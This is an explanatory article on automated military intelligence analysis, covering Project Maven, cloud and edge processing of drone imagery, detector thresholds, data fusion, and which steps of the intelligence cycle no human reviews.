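# Military intelligence without human analysts: cloud robotics, Big Data and automated analysis

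## What does it mean to process intelligence without human involvement?

Military intelligence is knowledge about an adversary or a place where forces may have to fight. Specialists assemble it for commanders from images, intercepted signals, documents and reports. Drones and satellites now supply far more of this material than people can examine, so armed forces send it over networks to shared computers, where software examines it first and, in some systems, carries out several later steps.

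One measure of the excess comes from Maxar Technologies, an American company that operates imaging satellites. In 2022 its chief technology officer told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of Maxar's imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maxar's satellites could then photograph 3.8 million square kilometres a day, according to Wyand's *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2022). At that rate, the analyst would cover about 120 square kilometres a day, a little more than the area of the city of Paris. That seems a fair pace for someone looking for single vehicles but much too slow for someone looking for new runways, so the 85-year estimate is only a rough guide. Maxar also sells automated analysis, so it has no reason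 to understate the volume. In January 2025 its chief executive said the enlarged fleet could photograph more than 6 million square kilometres a day, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). At the same pace, one person would need about 134 years to review that much imagery. The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar does.

Drones add video to the still images. A single drone produced many terabytes a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of that, Allen (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Analysts spent much of their time watching screens, counting cars or people, and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. Nobody ever looked at most of the data. The Pentagon had been hiring analysts as fast as it could for years, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told a 2017 conference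 that adding another 1,000 was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

Looking at images is only part of an analyst's work, and perhaps a small part. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the founding director of Project Maven, the US programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. In a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that before such systems his people spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis, while "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together." These figures are his recollection, not the result of a time study, and he has an interest in defending the programme. But he describes a different shortage from Maxar's. Analysts had to consult several unconnected systems, and sometimes carried printouts from terminals in different places. Software can fix much of this by connecting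 databases, without interpreting any images, and this probably accounts for some of the time that armed forces save with "AI".

### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence services divide their work into a sequence called the intelligence cycle: tasking, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Suppose a commander wants to know whether a mobile missile launcher has moved into a certain valley.

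Tasking is the choice of which sensor should look where, and when. In collection, a satellite photographs a valley, a drone films the road into it and an antenna records radio traffic. Processing makes these recordings usable by correcting the photograph for the satellite's angle, attaching coordinates and marking a long vehicle under some trees. Analysis determines what the vehicle is. It could be a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck, and the analyst compares it with the radio traffic and the previous day's photograph before judging what its arrival means. Dissemination sends the answer to the commander, with a place, a time and a degree of confidence. The commander will probably ask where the vehicle is going next, which starts the cycle again. The US military also calls the later steps "processing, exploitation and dissemination", where exploitation means drawing information out of the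 recordings.

Automation can enter this sequence at any point, not just in the middle, where people tend to picture software marking vehicles in photographs. Maxar's product chief, Peter Wilczynski, foresaw tools that would track changes in coarse satellite images and use them to cue sharper satellites, according to Defense One's *Who tells satellites where to take pictures?* (2024). A year later he described Sentry, a Maxar product that combines other companies' satellite data with Maxar's own and then schedules observations over key spots (Defense One, 2025). A satellite in low orbit may pass over an airfield only once a day, so a launcher that moves between passes is lost unless another satellite tracks it. With such a tool, one observation can trigger the next, and this can repeat several times before anybody asks a question.

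### Cloud robotics, edge computing and bulk data

Tahir and Parasuraman (2025), in *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics*, credit the roboticist James Kuffner with coining the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. They apply it to any robot or automated system that relies on cloud infrastructure for data or for running code, so that its sensing, computing and memory are not all in one unit. IEEE's *Cloud robotics* describes the robot more simply as supplying observations and receiving results.

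*Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010), a set of workshop slides, lists the advantages of cloud robotics. A robot that hands its heavy computing to a data centre can be cheaper and lighter, and its battery lasts longer. It can also use a shared store of knowledge to which every other robot contributes. To recognise an object, it would upload a picture and download the object's name, a 3D model and instructions for use. This is also a fair outline of automated image intelligence, where the object might be a vehicle under trees instead of a household item. However, a drone is a cloud robot in the full sense only when the answer comes back and changes what the drone does, for instance by turning its camera to follow the vehicle. A drone that only sends video to the ground does not meet this condition.

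Armed forces rarely use Kuffner's term. Air forces speak of a "combat cloud", a network through which aircraft and other platforms share sensor data. The Pentagon's broader label is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which its AI office describes as a series of interconnected capabilities rather than a single system. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, came closer to Kuffner's idea of a shared store of robot experience in December 2015, when he spoke of a "learning network", according to Defense One's *These Are the Decisions the Pentagon Wants to Leave to Robots*. His example was a salvo of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high, detects a defence that is not in its library and reports it over the network. A learning machine works out a response, but a person, the mission commander, changes the software of the next seven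 missiles.

Cloud robotics relies on distant data centres, and Tahir and Parasuraman name delay as a key drawback. Large volumes of data can also congest the network. The usual remedy is edge computing, which processes data on or near the sensor. Military drones have a further reason to use it, since an enemy may jam their link. Edge computing also affects what people can check afterwards. If software on the aircraft transmits only the frames in which it has detected a vehicle, nobody on the ground can look through the others.

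"Big Data" and "bulk data" also mean different things. DARPA's *Extracting Relevance from Mountains of Data* (2013) treats Big Data as a technological development in which storage and processing power have grown until analysts with the right tools can find patterns in enormous data sets. Bulk data is data of any size collected on many people or places at once, most of them of no intelligence interest, with no prior reason to look at most of them. The phone records of a small town are bulk data even if they fit on a laptop. A year of photographs of one missile base may be Big Data, but it is not bulk data because the base was chosen as a target.

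### Who looks at the result

"Where does the human belong in this process?" Cukor asked in an interview with Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*. For any single step of the cycle there are four possible arrangements:

- A person does the step, perhaps with ordinary software for viewing and measuring.
- Software produces a result, and a person approves or rejects each one before anyone uses it.
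- Software produces results and acts on them while a person watches and may intervene.
- Software produces a result and something else uses it before any person has seen it.

Military writers often compress this into a human who is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The shorthand causes trouble when people apply it to a whole system, because a system can use a different arrangement at every step. The hunt for the launcher might run like this:

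| Step | What happens | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | A change in a coarse satellite scan triggers a close-up pass | Nobody sees the cue before the satellite turns |
| Collection | A drone flies a programmed route along the valley | An operator watches and can take over |
| Processing | Software marks a possible launcher in the close-up | An analyst accepts or rejects the mark |
| Analysis | The vehicle might be a launcher, a decoy or a fuel truck | An analyst decides which |
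| Dissemination | Software sends the position to every unit in range | Nobody reads the message before it goes out |

An official could truthfully say that this system has a human in the loop, and also that it changes a satellite's tasks and alerts combat units without human involvement.

In the processing row, the analyst approves every mark but never opens the photographs in which the software marked nothing. Everyone who later uses the results relies on the software's finding that those photographs contain no launcher, though no person has checked it. Approving each alert therefore guards against false alarms but not against misses. Any system that exists because people cannot look at everything has to work this way to some extent.

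Human approval can also come to involve very little review. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, relays an officer's description of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person formally approved each result, but how much this differs from letting the results through unreviewed depends on what the officer had the time and information to notice.

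Processing intelligence without human involvement means that, at a given step, nobody looks at the result before something else depends on it. No arrangement removes people altogether, since someone chose the images from which the software learned and someone set the level of confidence at which it raises an alert. In *Autonomous Systems in the Intelligence Community*, an article in the CIA's journal, Holzer and Moses (2015) defined autonomous systems as those that take actions automatically under certain conditions, and included programs that run entirely inside computers. They added that autonomy multiplies resources but "does not remove the human from the system." That is true of the system as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether a person checks the result of a given step.

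Such processing also differs from an autonomous weapon. An automated finding is a claim about the world, such as that a launcher stood at certain coordinates at 6:40 in the morning. An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a further decision by a person. It needs findings to do so, but findings can be produced without such a weapon, and most lead only to further observation, such as another photograph. American officials insisted on this difference from the start. Work said in 2015 that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, though he made an exception for defence against attacks at machine speed and cited Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. When he set up Maven, Breaking Defense (2017) described it as software to sort drone video and "not SkyNet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

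In practice, the gap between identifying a target and striking it has narrowed. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines Maven's detections with many other data sources in one interface. A user can select a target that software has detected, compare the available ways to strike it and order the strike. General Chris Donahue, an early military user of the platform, agreed in Manson's book that Maven was a weapons system and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated." A person still gives the order, but if the detection is that person's only source of information, any error in it carries over into the strike.

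### From Mind's Eye to Project Maven

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was funding software to interpret video well before Maven. Its Mind's Eye programme began in September 2010, and by January 2011 DARPA had chosen 15 contractors, according to Communications of the ACM. Software of the time could recognise some objects, but Mind's Eye aimed to recognise actions, using a list of 48 verbs that included "approach", "fly" and "walk". The software also had to describe the actions, fill in what the camera had missed and flag anything unusual. Three of the contractors were to install the resulting software on camera-carrying ground robots. DARPA wanted such robots to replace scouts on dangerous watch duty, but reasoned that cameras alone would not make a force more effective, because people would still have to analyse the footage, UPI (2011)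 reported.

XDATA followed on 29 March 2012 as part of President Obama's Big Data initiative, with $25 million a year for four years, according to BigDATAwire (2012). It funded software to analyse large, imperfect and scattered data sets, including text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) lists it with a Pentagon-wide effort worth $250 million a year. That effort aimed to increase 100-fold what an analyst could extract from texts in any language, and to increase by a similar amount the number of objects and events an analyst could observe. By 2015 Work had made learning machines central to his "third offset" strategy, a plan to regain a military edge over Russia and China. *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* (Sadler, 2016) lists the strategy's five building blocks, including human-machine collaboration and autonomous deep-learning systems, which learn from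 examples using many-layered neural networks. For intelligence, Work wanted machines to search data for early signs of unrest and alert analysts to them.

On 26 April 2017 Work signed the memo that created Project Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The project's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing, exploitation and dissemination of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. That wording does not make clear which of the four arrangements Work had in mind. Cukor was more modest in public. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he spoke of 38 classes of object and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, far less than the 100-fold gain of the Big Data years. He also said that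 AI would not be "selecting a target" in combat any time soon. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous. Allen, who admired the project, pointed out that drone video can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and so may be open to attack.

Maven's first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, after people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand. Allen reported strong praise from users that same month, but Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people years later, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. She reports that even after it had begun to help, more than half of its detections were wrong. Her account deserves more weight because Allen was writing within weeks of the first deployment. She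 also describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

Google was an early partner in Maven, but many of its employees learned of this only in 2018. After they protested, the company decided not to renew its contract and promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. Palantir, a data-integration company, became Maven's main industrial partner. Google's algorithms still supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

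## How does sensor data become a machine-made finding?

Maven's first algorithms drew boxes around objects in drone video. This is one step in a chain that begins at the camera and may end with an alert on a commander's map, and errors can enter at any step. Suppose one frame from the drone filming the road into the valley shows a long vehicle half hidden by trees, about 20 pixels long and 5 wide. A high-definition frame has some two million pixels, so the vehicle fills roughly one part in 20,000 of it.

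### The frame and its metadata

Drone video is of little use for finding a vehicle unless it comes with coordinates, so NATO's standard for such video, STANAG 4609, pairs the images with a stream of metadata. According to ImpleoTV (2025), a company that sells software for this video, the metadata has dozens of fields, including the time, the aircraft's position and altitude, and the direction of the camera. The standard offers two ways to tie the metadata to the images. The stricter one gives each packet of metadata a time stamp on the video's own timeline. The looser one only places the packet near the frame, and the receiving software may have to treat the two as a match. If the drone is flying at 70 metres a second, a mismatch of half a second puts its recorded position 35 metres from its true one.

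An encoder then compresses the video. Raw high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits a second. ImpleoTV's example of a compressed feed takes 4 megabits a second with the common H.264 method, or about 2 with the newer H.265. The encoder does this largely by recording only what has changed since the previous frame and by discarding fine detail, such as a vehicle that covers 100 pixels.

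Moderate compression of drone images does little harm to object detection, but heavy compression can make small objects much harder to detect. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs* (2022) reports a setting that nearly halved the size of drone photographs and lowered detection accuracy by about 5 percent. *Spend the Bits Where the Tiny Objects Are* (Qi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested heavier compression on VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs in which 36 percent of the objects cover less area than a square of 16 by 16 pixels. For objects that small, compressing the images to 0.2 bits per pixel cut a detector's average precision from 8.72 to 4.58. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more real objects, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes that fit more closely. The measure is strict, but the detector was weak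 on such objects even before compression. High-definition video at 5 megabits a second has only about 0.08 bits per pixel, but the comparison is loose because Qi and colleagues compressed every frame as a separate still, while a video encoder can reuse detail from neighbouring frames.

### Training a detector

Before software can mark vehicles in images, people have to label examples for it. They draw a box round every object of interest in thousands of images and name its class. A neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, then processes the same images. For each image it produces many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class. A training program compares this output with the human boxes and computes an error, which is large if a real launcher received a low score or bare ground received a high one. The program adjusts the network's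 numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers then fix these numbers and run the network on new images, a step called inference.

The network outputs a score because the pixels are rarely enough to identify an object with certainty. Twenty pixels under trees could be a launcher, a fuel truck or a shadow, and similar patches in the training images will have had different labels. The network minimizes its average error by giving such patches an intermediate score. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which the software reports a detection. A lower threshold detects more real launchers but also mistakes more shadows for launchers.

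Qi and colleagues warn that the meaning of a detector's score varies with the size of the object, so a score of 0.6 should not be read as a 60 percent chance that the vehicle is there. They ran their detector on images it had not trained on, sorted its detections by score and box size, and counted how many in each group were correct. The resulting table is used to convert a raw score into an estimated probability, a process called calibration. A table made with summer images of one country may well be inaccurate in another country or in winter, so an armed force would need to repeat the exercise wherever it sends the drone.

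### On the aircraft or in the data centre

The detector can run on the drone, in a distant data centre or somewhere in between. The choice depends largely on how much data the link can carry. A feed of 5 megabits a second, sent round the clock, adds up to 54 gigabytes a day. If the drone runs the detector and sends only a 1-kilobyte detection record every second, it sends about 86 megabytes a day, 625 times less.

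| What the drone sends | Data per day | What people on the ground can check |
|---|---|---|
| Video at 5 megabits a second | 54 GB | Everything the camera filmed, at the quality that survived compression |
| One 1 kB record and one 20 kB image crop a second | 1.8 GB | Whether the marked object looks like a launcher |
| One 1 kB record a second | 86 MB | Only the class, position, time and score |

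Part of the saving comes from reporting only once a second. If the drone instead sent a record for each of ten vehicles in all 30 frames, the records would take up 2.4 megabits a second, about half as much as the video.

A drone that sends image crops must decide which ones to send, and a simple threshold on detection scores does this badly for small objects. In one test by Qi and colleagues, the sender transmitted only regions that its detector scored at least 0.25. This discarded 41.5 percent of all tiny objects before transmission, more than compression and the receiving detector lost combined.

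Their alternative penalizes each region for its size. The sender adds up the calibrated probabilities that the region's detections are real, subtracts a fixed penalty per kilobyte, and sends the region if the result is positive. With a penalty of 0.1 per kilobyte, a 2-kilobyte region with three doubtful detections, each with a probability of 0.2, scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the drone sends it. A 10-kilobyte region with one nearly certain vehicle scores 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the drone does not send it. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone would have made the opposite choice both times. For tiny objects, the method needed 42.4 percent fewer bits than the best-tuned threshold to reach the same accuracy. Over objects of all sizes, it needed 25.4 percent more, because it drops large regions first when the drone can send little data. It would suit a search for distant vehicles better than a close look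 at an airfield.

Delay matters as well as volume. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) timed a small model that answers written questions about images. It took 2.76 seconds per request on the kind of computer that drones carry and 0.72 seconds on a server. These times exclude network delays, so the server is faster only if the upload takes less than about two seconds. Uploading a 1-megabyte photograph would take 3.8 seconds at 2.1 megabits per second, the average in the worst stretch of the mobile-network recording they used, and 0.2 seconds at the 43.5 megabits per second of a moderate stretch.

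Azimi and colleagues also tried splitting the model, so that the drone turned the image into numbers and the server produced the answer. That took 2.09 seconds before transmission. For a widescreen image, the drone would have to send about 480,000 numbers, which at two bytes each is nearly as much data as the photograph itself, so splitting a model does not necessarily reduce the load on the link. The researchers concluded that no arrangement was best in all conditions.

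### Offloading as a sequence of decisions

Since conditions change during a flight, the drone might choose afresh for each frame. Chinchali, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Network Offloading Policies for Cloud Robotics*, worked out how a robot could do so. At each frame it has four options:

- reuse the last answer from its onboard model
- reuse the last answer from the cloud
- run the onboard model on the new frame
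- send the new frame to the cloud.

The robot has a limited budget of cloud queries, so one that it spends now will not be available later. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a chain of choices in which each one affects the situation at the next. Here the situation consists of how much the picture has changed since the previous frame, the two stored answers and their ages, the queries left and the time left. After each choice the robot receives a reward:

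reward = −α × error − β × cost

The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Reusing an answer carries no penalty, running the onboard model carries a penalty of 0.4, and querying the cloud carries a penalty of 8. The weights α and β set how much accuracy matters relative to computing and network use. Chinchali and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices in many simulated runs and gradually favours those that bring a higher total reward.

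The test task was recognising faces in video. In the simulation, one person stayed in view for several frames before another appeared, and some of the people were unknown to the onboard model. The "cloud" was a human who always gave the right answer. The learned policy's median reward was at least 2.6 times that of the alternatives, which included choosing at random, always using the onboard model, querying the cloud at regular intervals, and sending the frames on which the onboard model was least confident. It reached 70 percent of the reward of an ideal policy that had access to every future frame. The gains were smaller on a real onboard computer with live video of volunteers, where a larger recognition model served as the cloud. In that test, the learned policy earned 1.6 times the reward of onboard processing alone and 1.35 times that of regular cloud queries.

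Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described the improvement as "almost two-and-a-half times the benchmarks" in key vision tasks. The ratio compares rewards, though it could easily be mistaken for a gain in accuracy, and the researchers chose the penalties used to calculate those rewards. The printed weights are also odd. With α at 1 and β at 7, one cloud query carries the same penalty as 56 wrong answers, so a policy that maximised this reward would almost never use the cloud. The two values may have been swapped in the text.

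In the simulation, the learned policy was more accurate than querying the cloud at regular intervals, even though the cloud's answers were always right. On the regular schedule, the robot kept reusing an old answer after a new person had come into view, whereas the learned policy saved queries for when they helped most. The same would apply to a drone that passes from an empty road to a crowded one. But a search for launchers needs different penalties for errors and queries than a face-recognition demonstration does, and whoever sets them decides how many missed launchers to accept in exchange for fewer radio transmissions.

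### When the link is slow or jammed

If the network fails, the robot in Chinchali's design falls back on its onboard model, which is less accurate. A drone without an onboard detector can only record the video and bring it home, by which time the launcher has probably gone. Even a short delay matters, since a vehicle driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds.

When the link is slow but still working, the drone can lower the quality of its video and add a few sharp stills, as *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) proposes. The video would show that something is there, and the stills would show enough detail to identify it. Newer transmission methods can also resend lost packets, according to ImpleoTV. None of these methods help if a jammer blocks the link completely.

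Armed forces have therefore tried to bring the data centre closer to the fighting. *Assessing the use of tactical clouds to enhance warfighter effectiveness* (Magar, 2014), a report for Canada's defence research agency, compared four arrangements. The first was a distant central cloud, and the second was a shipping container of computers at a forward base or on a ship. The third was a "cloudlet", a data centre in a box that would ride in a military vehicle and do heavy computing for the devices soldiers carry. In the fourth, a "pico-cloud", those devices would pool their own computing power. Magar considered cloudlets the most promising and doubted that the batteries of handheld devices could support a pico-cloud. He also pointed out that local computers let a unit keep working with the data it already has when its link is bad, but do not repair the link.

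The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery side of Maven, has since built equipment at several of these levels. Albon (2023) reported in *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to demo data processing node* that the agency was developing four regional edge nodes around the world. It also has two smaller systems for units in the field, which its director described in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). MAPSTER gathers stills and video from drones into one repository for users to download. GAMBLER creates detection models in the field, runs them on drone imagery and sends the results to handheld devices connected to tactical radios. Whitworth said training it to find a new kind of object took hours or days instead of months.

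In May 2025 the developers tested GAMBLER near Fort Bragg, North Carolina, where people carrying backpacks and weapons moved around a training village and tunnels. According to NGA, the system sent detections and small image tiles by portable radio to places across the United States. This output corresponds to the middle row of the table above and lets a distant recipient check what the software marked. The team also ran the software on smaller, low-power hardware, and AFCEA's *NGA Deals AI Hand With GAMBLER* describes a prototype the size of a lunch box. NGA said the smaller version "performed very well" but gave no detection rates. Those rates would be useful because soldiers train a model in a few hours, and its training images may show only one village in one kind of light.

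### From pixels to a moving object on a map

Wherever the detector runs, its box gives the vehicle's position in the image, not on the ground. To find the ground position, software draws a line from the camera through the centre of the box and calculates where it meets the terrain. This requires the aircraft's position, the camera's exact angle, the time of the frame and a map of ground heights.

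A small error in the camera's angle causes a larger location error as the camera tilts further from the vertical. On flat ground, a camera at height *h*, tilted by an angle *θ* from the vertical, points at a target *h* tan *θ* from the spot directly below it. An error of *δ* radians in the tilt moves that target point by about *hδ*/cos²*θ*. At 5,000 metres, an error of half a degree shifts the vehicle's estimated position by 44 metres if the camera points straight down, by 87 metres at 45 degrees and by 175 metres at 60 degrees. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) reported the same tendency in tests with a small drone, where the average error was 1.5 metres with the camera pointing straight down and 3.6 metres at 45 degrees. The metadata may also be wrong. *ContinuLoc* (2026) found that the headings in raw drone flight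 logs can differ considerably from the true direction.

Tracking links the detections from successive frames. The software predicts where each vehicle should appear next and assigns it the detection that fits best. Many trackers ignore detections with low scores, but ByteTrack uses nearly every detection. This should help when a vehicle drives under trees and its score drops. If two trucks pass each other under the trees, the tracker may confuse them and attach one truck's history to the other.

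The chain has now produced a record. According to ImpleoTV, a standard format for such records has fields for the box, the geographic position, the track number and the confidence. In *Standards for Motion* (Buxbaum, 2011), a software executive complained that the standards of the day had tags for the scene, the sensor and the aircraft, but none for objects seen in a video. She argued that such a tag would let an analyst search for large vehicles at a given place and time instead of watching two hours of footage.

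### Fusing the record with other sources

The drone's record may be one of several about the same vehicle. A radar aircraft may have tracked it, and an antenna may have picked up its radio signals. Data fusion combines such records into one account, and the Maven Smart System does this on a large scale. US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting as cited by CSIS. The number has since grown.

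Sensor data must first be in a common format. Manufacturers built many military sensors with their own data formats, and an agreed standard helps only if people follow it. In 2011 a software director told Buxbaum that nobody truly enforced the video standards on small tactical drones. Users could still watch the footage, but problems began when they sent it to a central system. Garbled metadata could lead an inexperienced analyst to place the scene in the wrong location.

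The next step is a shared data model, or ontology, which lists the kinds of thing the database can contain, such as vehicles, units and airfields, along with their properties and the possible relations between them. The drone's "truck" and the radar's "wheeled vehicle" can then become the same type of object. With a shared model, 179 sources need only 179 translations, rather than up to 15,931, one for each pair. But every source has to fit the model. If the ontology has an entry for "launcher" but none for "launcher or fuel truck", the drone's record may lose its uncertainty about the vehicle when it enters the database.

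Entity resolution then decides which records refer to the same thing. A common method compares how likely the similarities would be if the records matched and if they did not. Suppose a radar reports a vehicle 60 metres from the position the drone recorded for the truck. Two reports of the same vehicle lie this close together 90 percent of the time, and reports of different vehicles 5 percent of the time, so the distance multiplies the odds of a match by 18. Both records also describe a long vehicle, which doubles the odds, for a combined factor of 36. But if 50 vehicles in the valley could have caused the radar report, the match is still more likely to be wrong than right, because the odds started at 1 to 49 and are now 36 to 49, a probability of 42 percent.

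The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent. If the radar operator wrote "long vehicle" after looking at the drone video, the software has counted one observation twice.

A wrong match can do more damage than a wrong detection. If the vehicle is a fuel truck and the software links it to radio transmissions from a missile unit, the database will treat the truck as a launcher. A farm where it stopped last week becomes a suspected hiding place, and a van that parked beside it becomes a support vehicle. Software that schedules satellites might then order a closer look at the farm. An analyst who opens the farm's record finds video, radar and radio evidence that all seems to indicate a missile unit, although the connection depends on a single mistaken link.

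To undo this, the database must track which records led to which conclusions. The standard format can help, since a detection record can refer to the algorithm that made it and the ontology that supplied its label, as ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* explains. But the score in that record applies only to the detection, so an object can be identified as a truck with 95 percent confidence while the database is wrong about whose truck it is.

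### Storage, alerts and the Maven interface

NGA stored more than 290 petabytes of data in Amazon's cloud by May 2025, according to Whitworth, and its models produced millions of detections a day. At five seconds each, reviewing one million detections would take about 174 people a full eight-hour day. NGA therefore also uses AI to sift the detections. An alert might depend on a rule such as "report any launcher with a score above 0.7 within 20 kilometres of this road", or on a second model that ranks detections by importance. Either way, people see only the detections that software has selected.

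In the Maven Smart System, detections from Maven's image models appear as yellow boxes on satellite pictures or drone video, and a user can confirm or correct the label. The platform also accepts detections from other companies' models. According to CSIS, Palantir's documentation also lists tools for following the battle, managing targets, planning operations and sharing intelligence with allies, and a layer of language models. The map can show friendly forces and civilian populations together with the detections. Once a user chooses a target, an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The sharing tool can automatically send approved material to partner networks.

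Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that the same work had once taken eight or nine systems, in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right." Copying by hand was slow and surely introduced mistakes, but it also gave several people a chance to notice that the vehicle on radar and the vehicle seen by the drone were on different roads. When one platform handles the detection from start to finish, people have that chance only if someone designs a check into the platform.

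### How the data returns to the model

After the mission, the frame can also be used to train the detector. When an analyst corrects "launcher" to "fuel truck", engineers add the frame with its new label to the training data, retrain the detector and send the new version to every drone. Correcting one drone's error thus improves detection on all of them. This is the shared store of knowledge that Kuffner had in mind for cloud robots.

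No fleet can send back everything it records. The Stanford researchers suggested that a robot should ideally upload about 1 percent of its visual data each day for people to label, according to Stanford HAI. For the drone with the 5-megabit feed, that is 540 megabytes, or about 14 minutes of video out of 24 hours. The choice of footage affects what the next model can detect. Frames that the detector classified with low confidence are an obvious choice, because labeling them improves it most. But those frames will not include a launcher that it classified as bare ground with high confidence, so the next version may repeat the error. A random sample would eventually catch some of these cases, but people would have to spend many hours looking at empty road.

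The labels can also be wrong. If an analyst accepts detections without checking them properly, the machine's errors enter the training data as labels that look human-approved. Retraining also changes how the network scores objects, so a score of 0.7 from the new version may not mean what it did before. Engineers need to repeat the calibration and reset the alert thresholds with each update, or the same rule will let through a different set of vehicles.

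## How accurate is automatic detection in imagery, and what does triage miss?

Suppose the search for mobile launchers widens from one valley to a region. Software cuts the day's satellite photographs into a million tiles, 100 of which show a launcher, and flags every tile where its detector gives an object a score above the threshold. Analysts look only at the flagged tiles. This is triage, and its value depends on three numbers. Recall, *r*, is the share of launcher tiles that the software flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of tiles without a launcher that it flags. Prevalence, *p*, is the share of all tiles that contain a launcher, here 0.0001.

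A share *rp* of all the tiles contain a launcher and raise an alert. A share *f*(1 − *p*) are empty and raise one anyway. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.005 finds nine launchers in ten and wrongly flags one empty tile in 200. If 100 of a million tiles contain a launcher, the detector raises about 5,000 false alerts from the 999,900 empty tiles along with its 90 correct ones, so its precision is about 1.8 percent.

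The low precision is mostly due to the rarity of launchers across the region. If analysts use the same detector on a missile base where one tile in ten shows a launcher, the same *r* and *f* give a precision of 95 percent. A supplier could honestly report that figure, and a buyer who searched a whole region would still find that 98 alerts in 100 were wrong. To reach 50 percent precision in the regional search with the same recall, the software could flag no more than about one empty tile in 11,000.

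A detector with 1.8 percent precision can still be useful. Launchers appear in one of every 10,000 tiles overall, but in one of every 57 flagged tiles. At five seconds a tile, an analyst could check the flagged tiles in about seven hours, while checking all the tiles would take nearly 1,400 hours.

Officials and reporters most often use the word "accuracy", which can hide all of this. If it means the share of tiles classified correctly, the detector above scores 99.5 percent, and a program that never flags anything scores 99.99 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week into its combat trials. That figure could be consistent with Manson's finding, relayed by Kraus, that more than half of the early detections were wrong. For example, software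 that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alerts has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 44 percent.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows what three thresholds would mean for the regional search, using invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Launchers found | False alerts | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.0002 | 60 | 200 | 23% | 22 minutes |
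| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 7 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 98 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 70 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds 30 more launchers, with 160 extra false alerts for each. Lowering it further to 0.4 finds eight more, with about 5,600 extra false alerts for each. A commander who would accept up to 1,000 false alerts to find one more launcher should stop at 0.7. A false alert may lead to someone's death if the alerts feed a list of targets, but it does little harm if they only cue another satellite pass, so a low threshold makes sense in that case.

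Video complicates the choice because the detector examines the same object many times. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said that Maven's first algorithms judged each frame separately, so their marks flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked far too much, which is partly why their users in Somalia gave up on them.

One remedy is to raise an alert only when the detector marks an object in at least three of five successive frames. If it marks a real vehicle in 60 percent of frames and a given patch of bare ground in 5 percent, and the frames are independent, this rule raises recall to 68 percent and cuts the false positive rate to about 0.1 percent. The real gain is smaller because successive frames are nearly identical. A shadow that resembles a launcher in one frame will probably resemble it in the next four.

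### What nobody reviews

At a threshold of 0.7, the software in the regional search misses ten launchers. They are among the 994,910 tiles it rejected, which no analyst opens.

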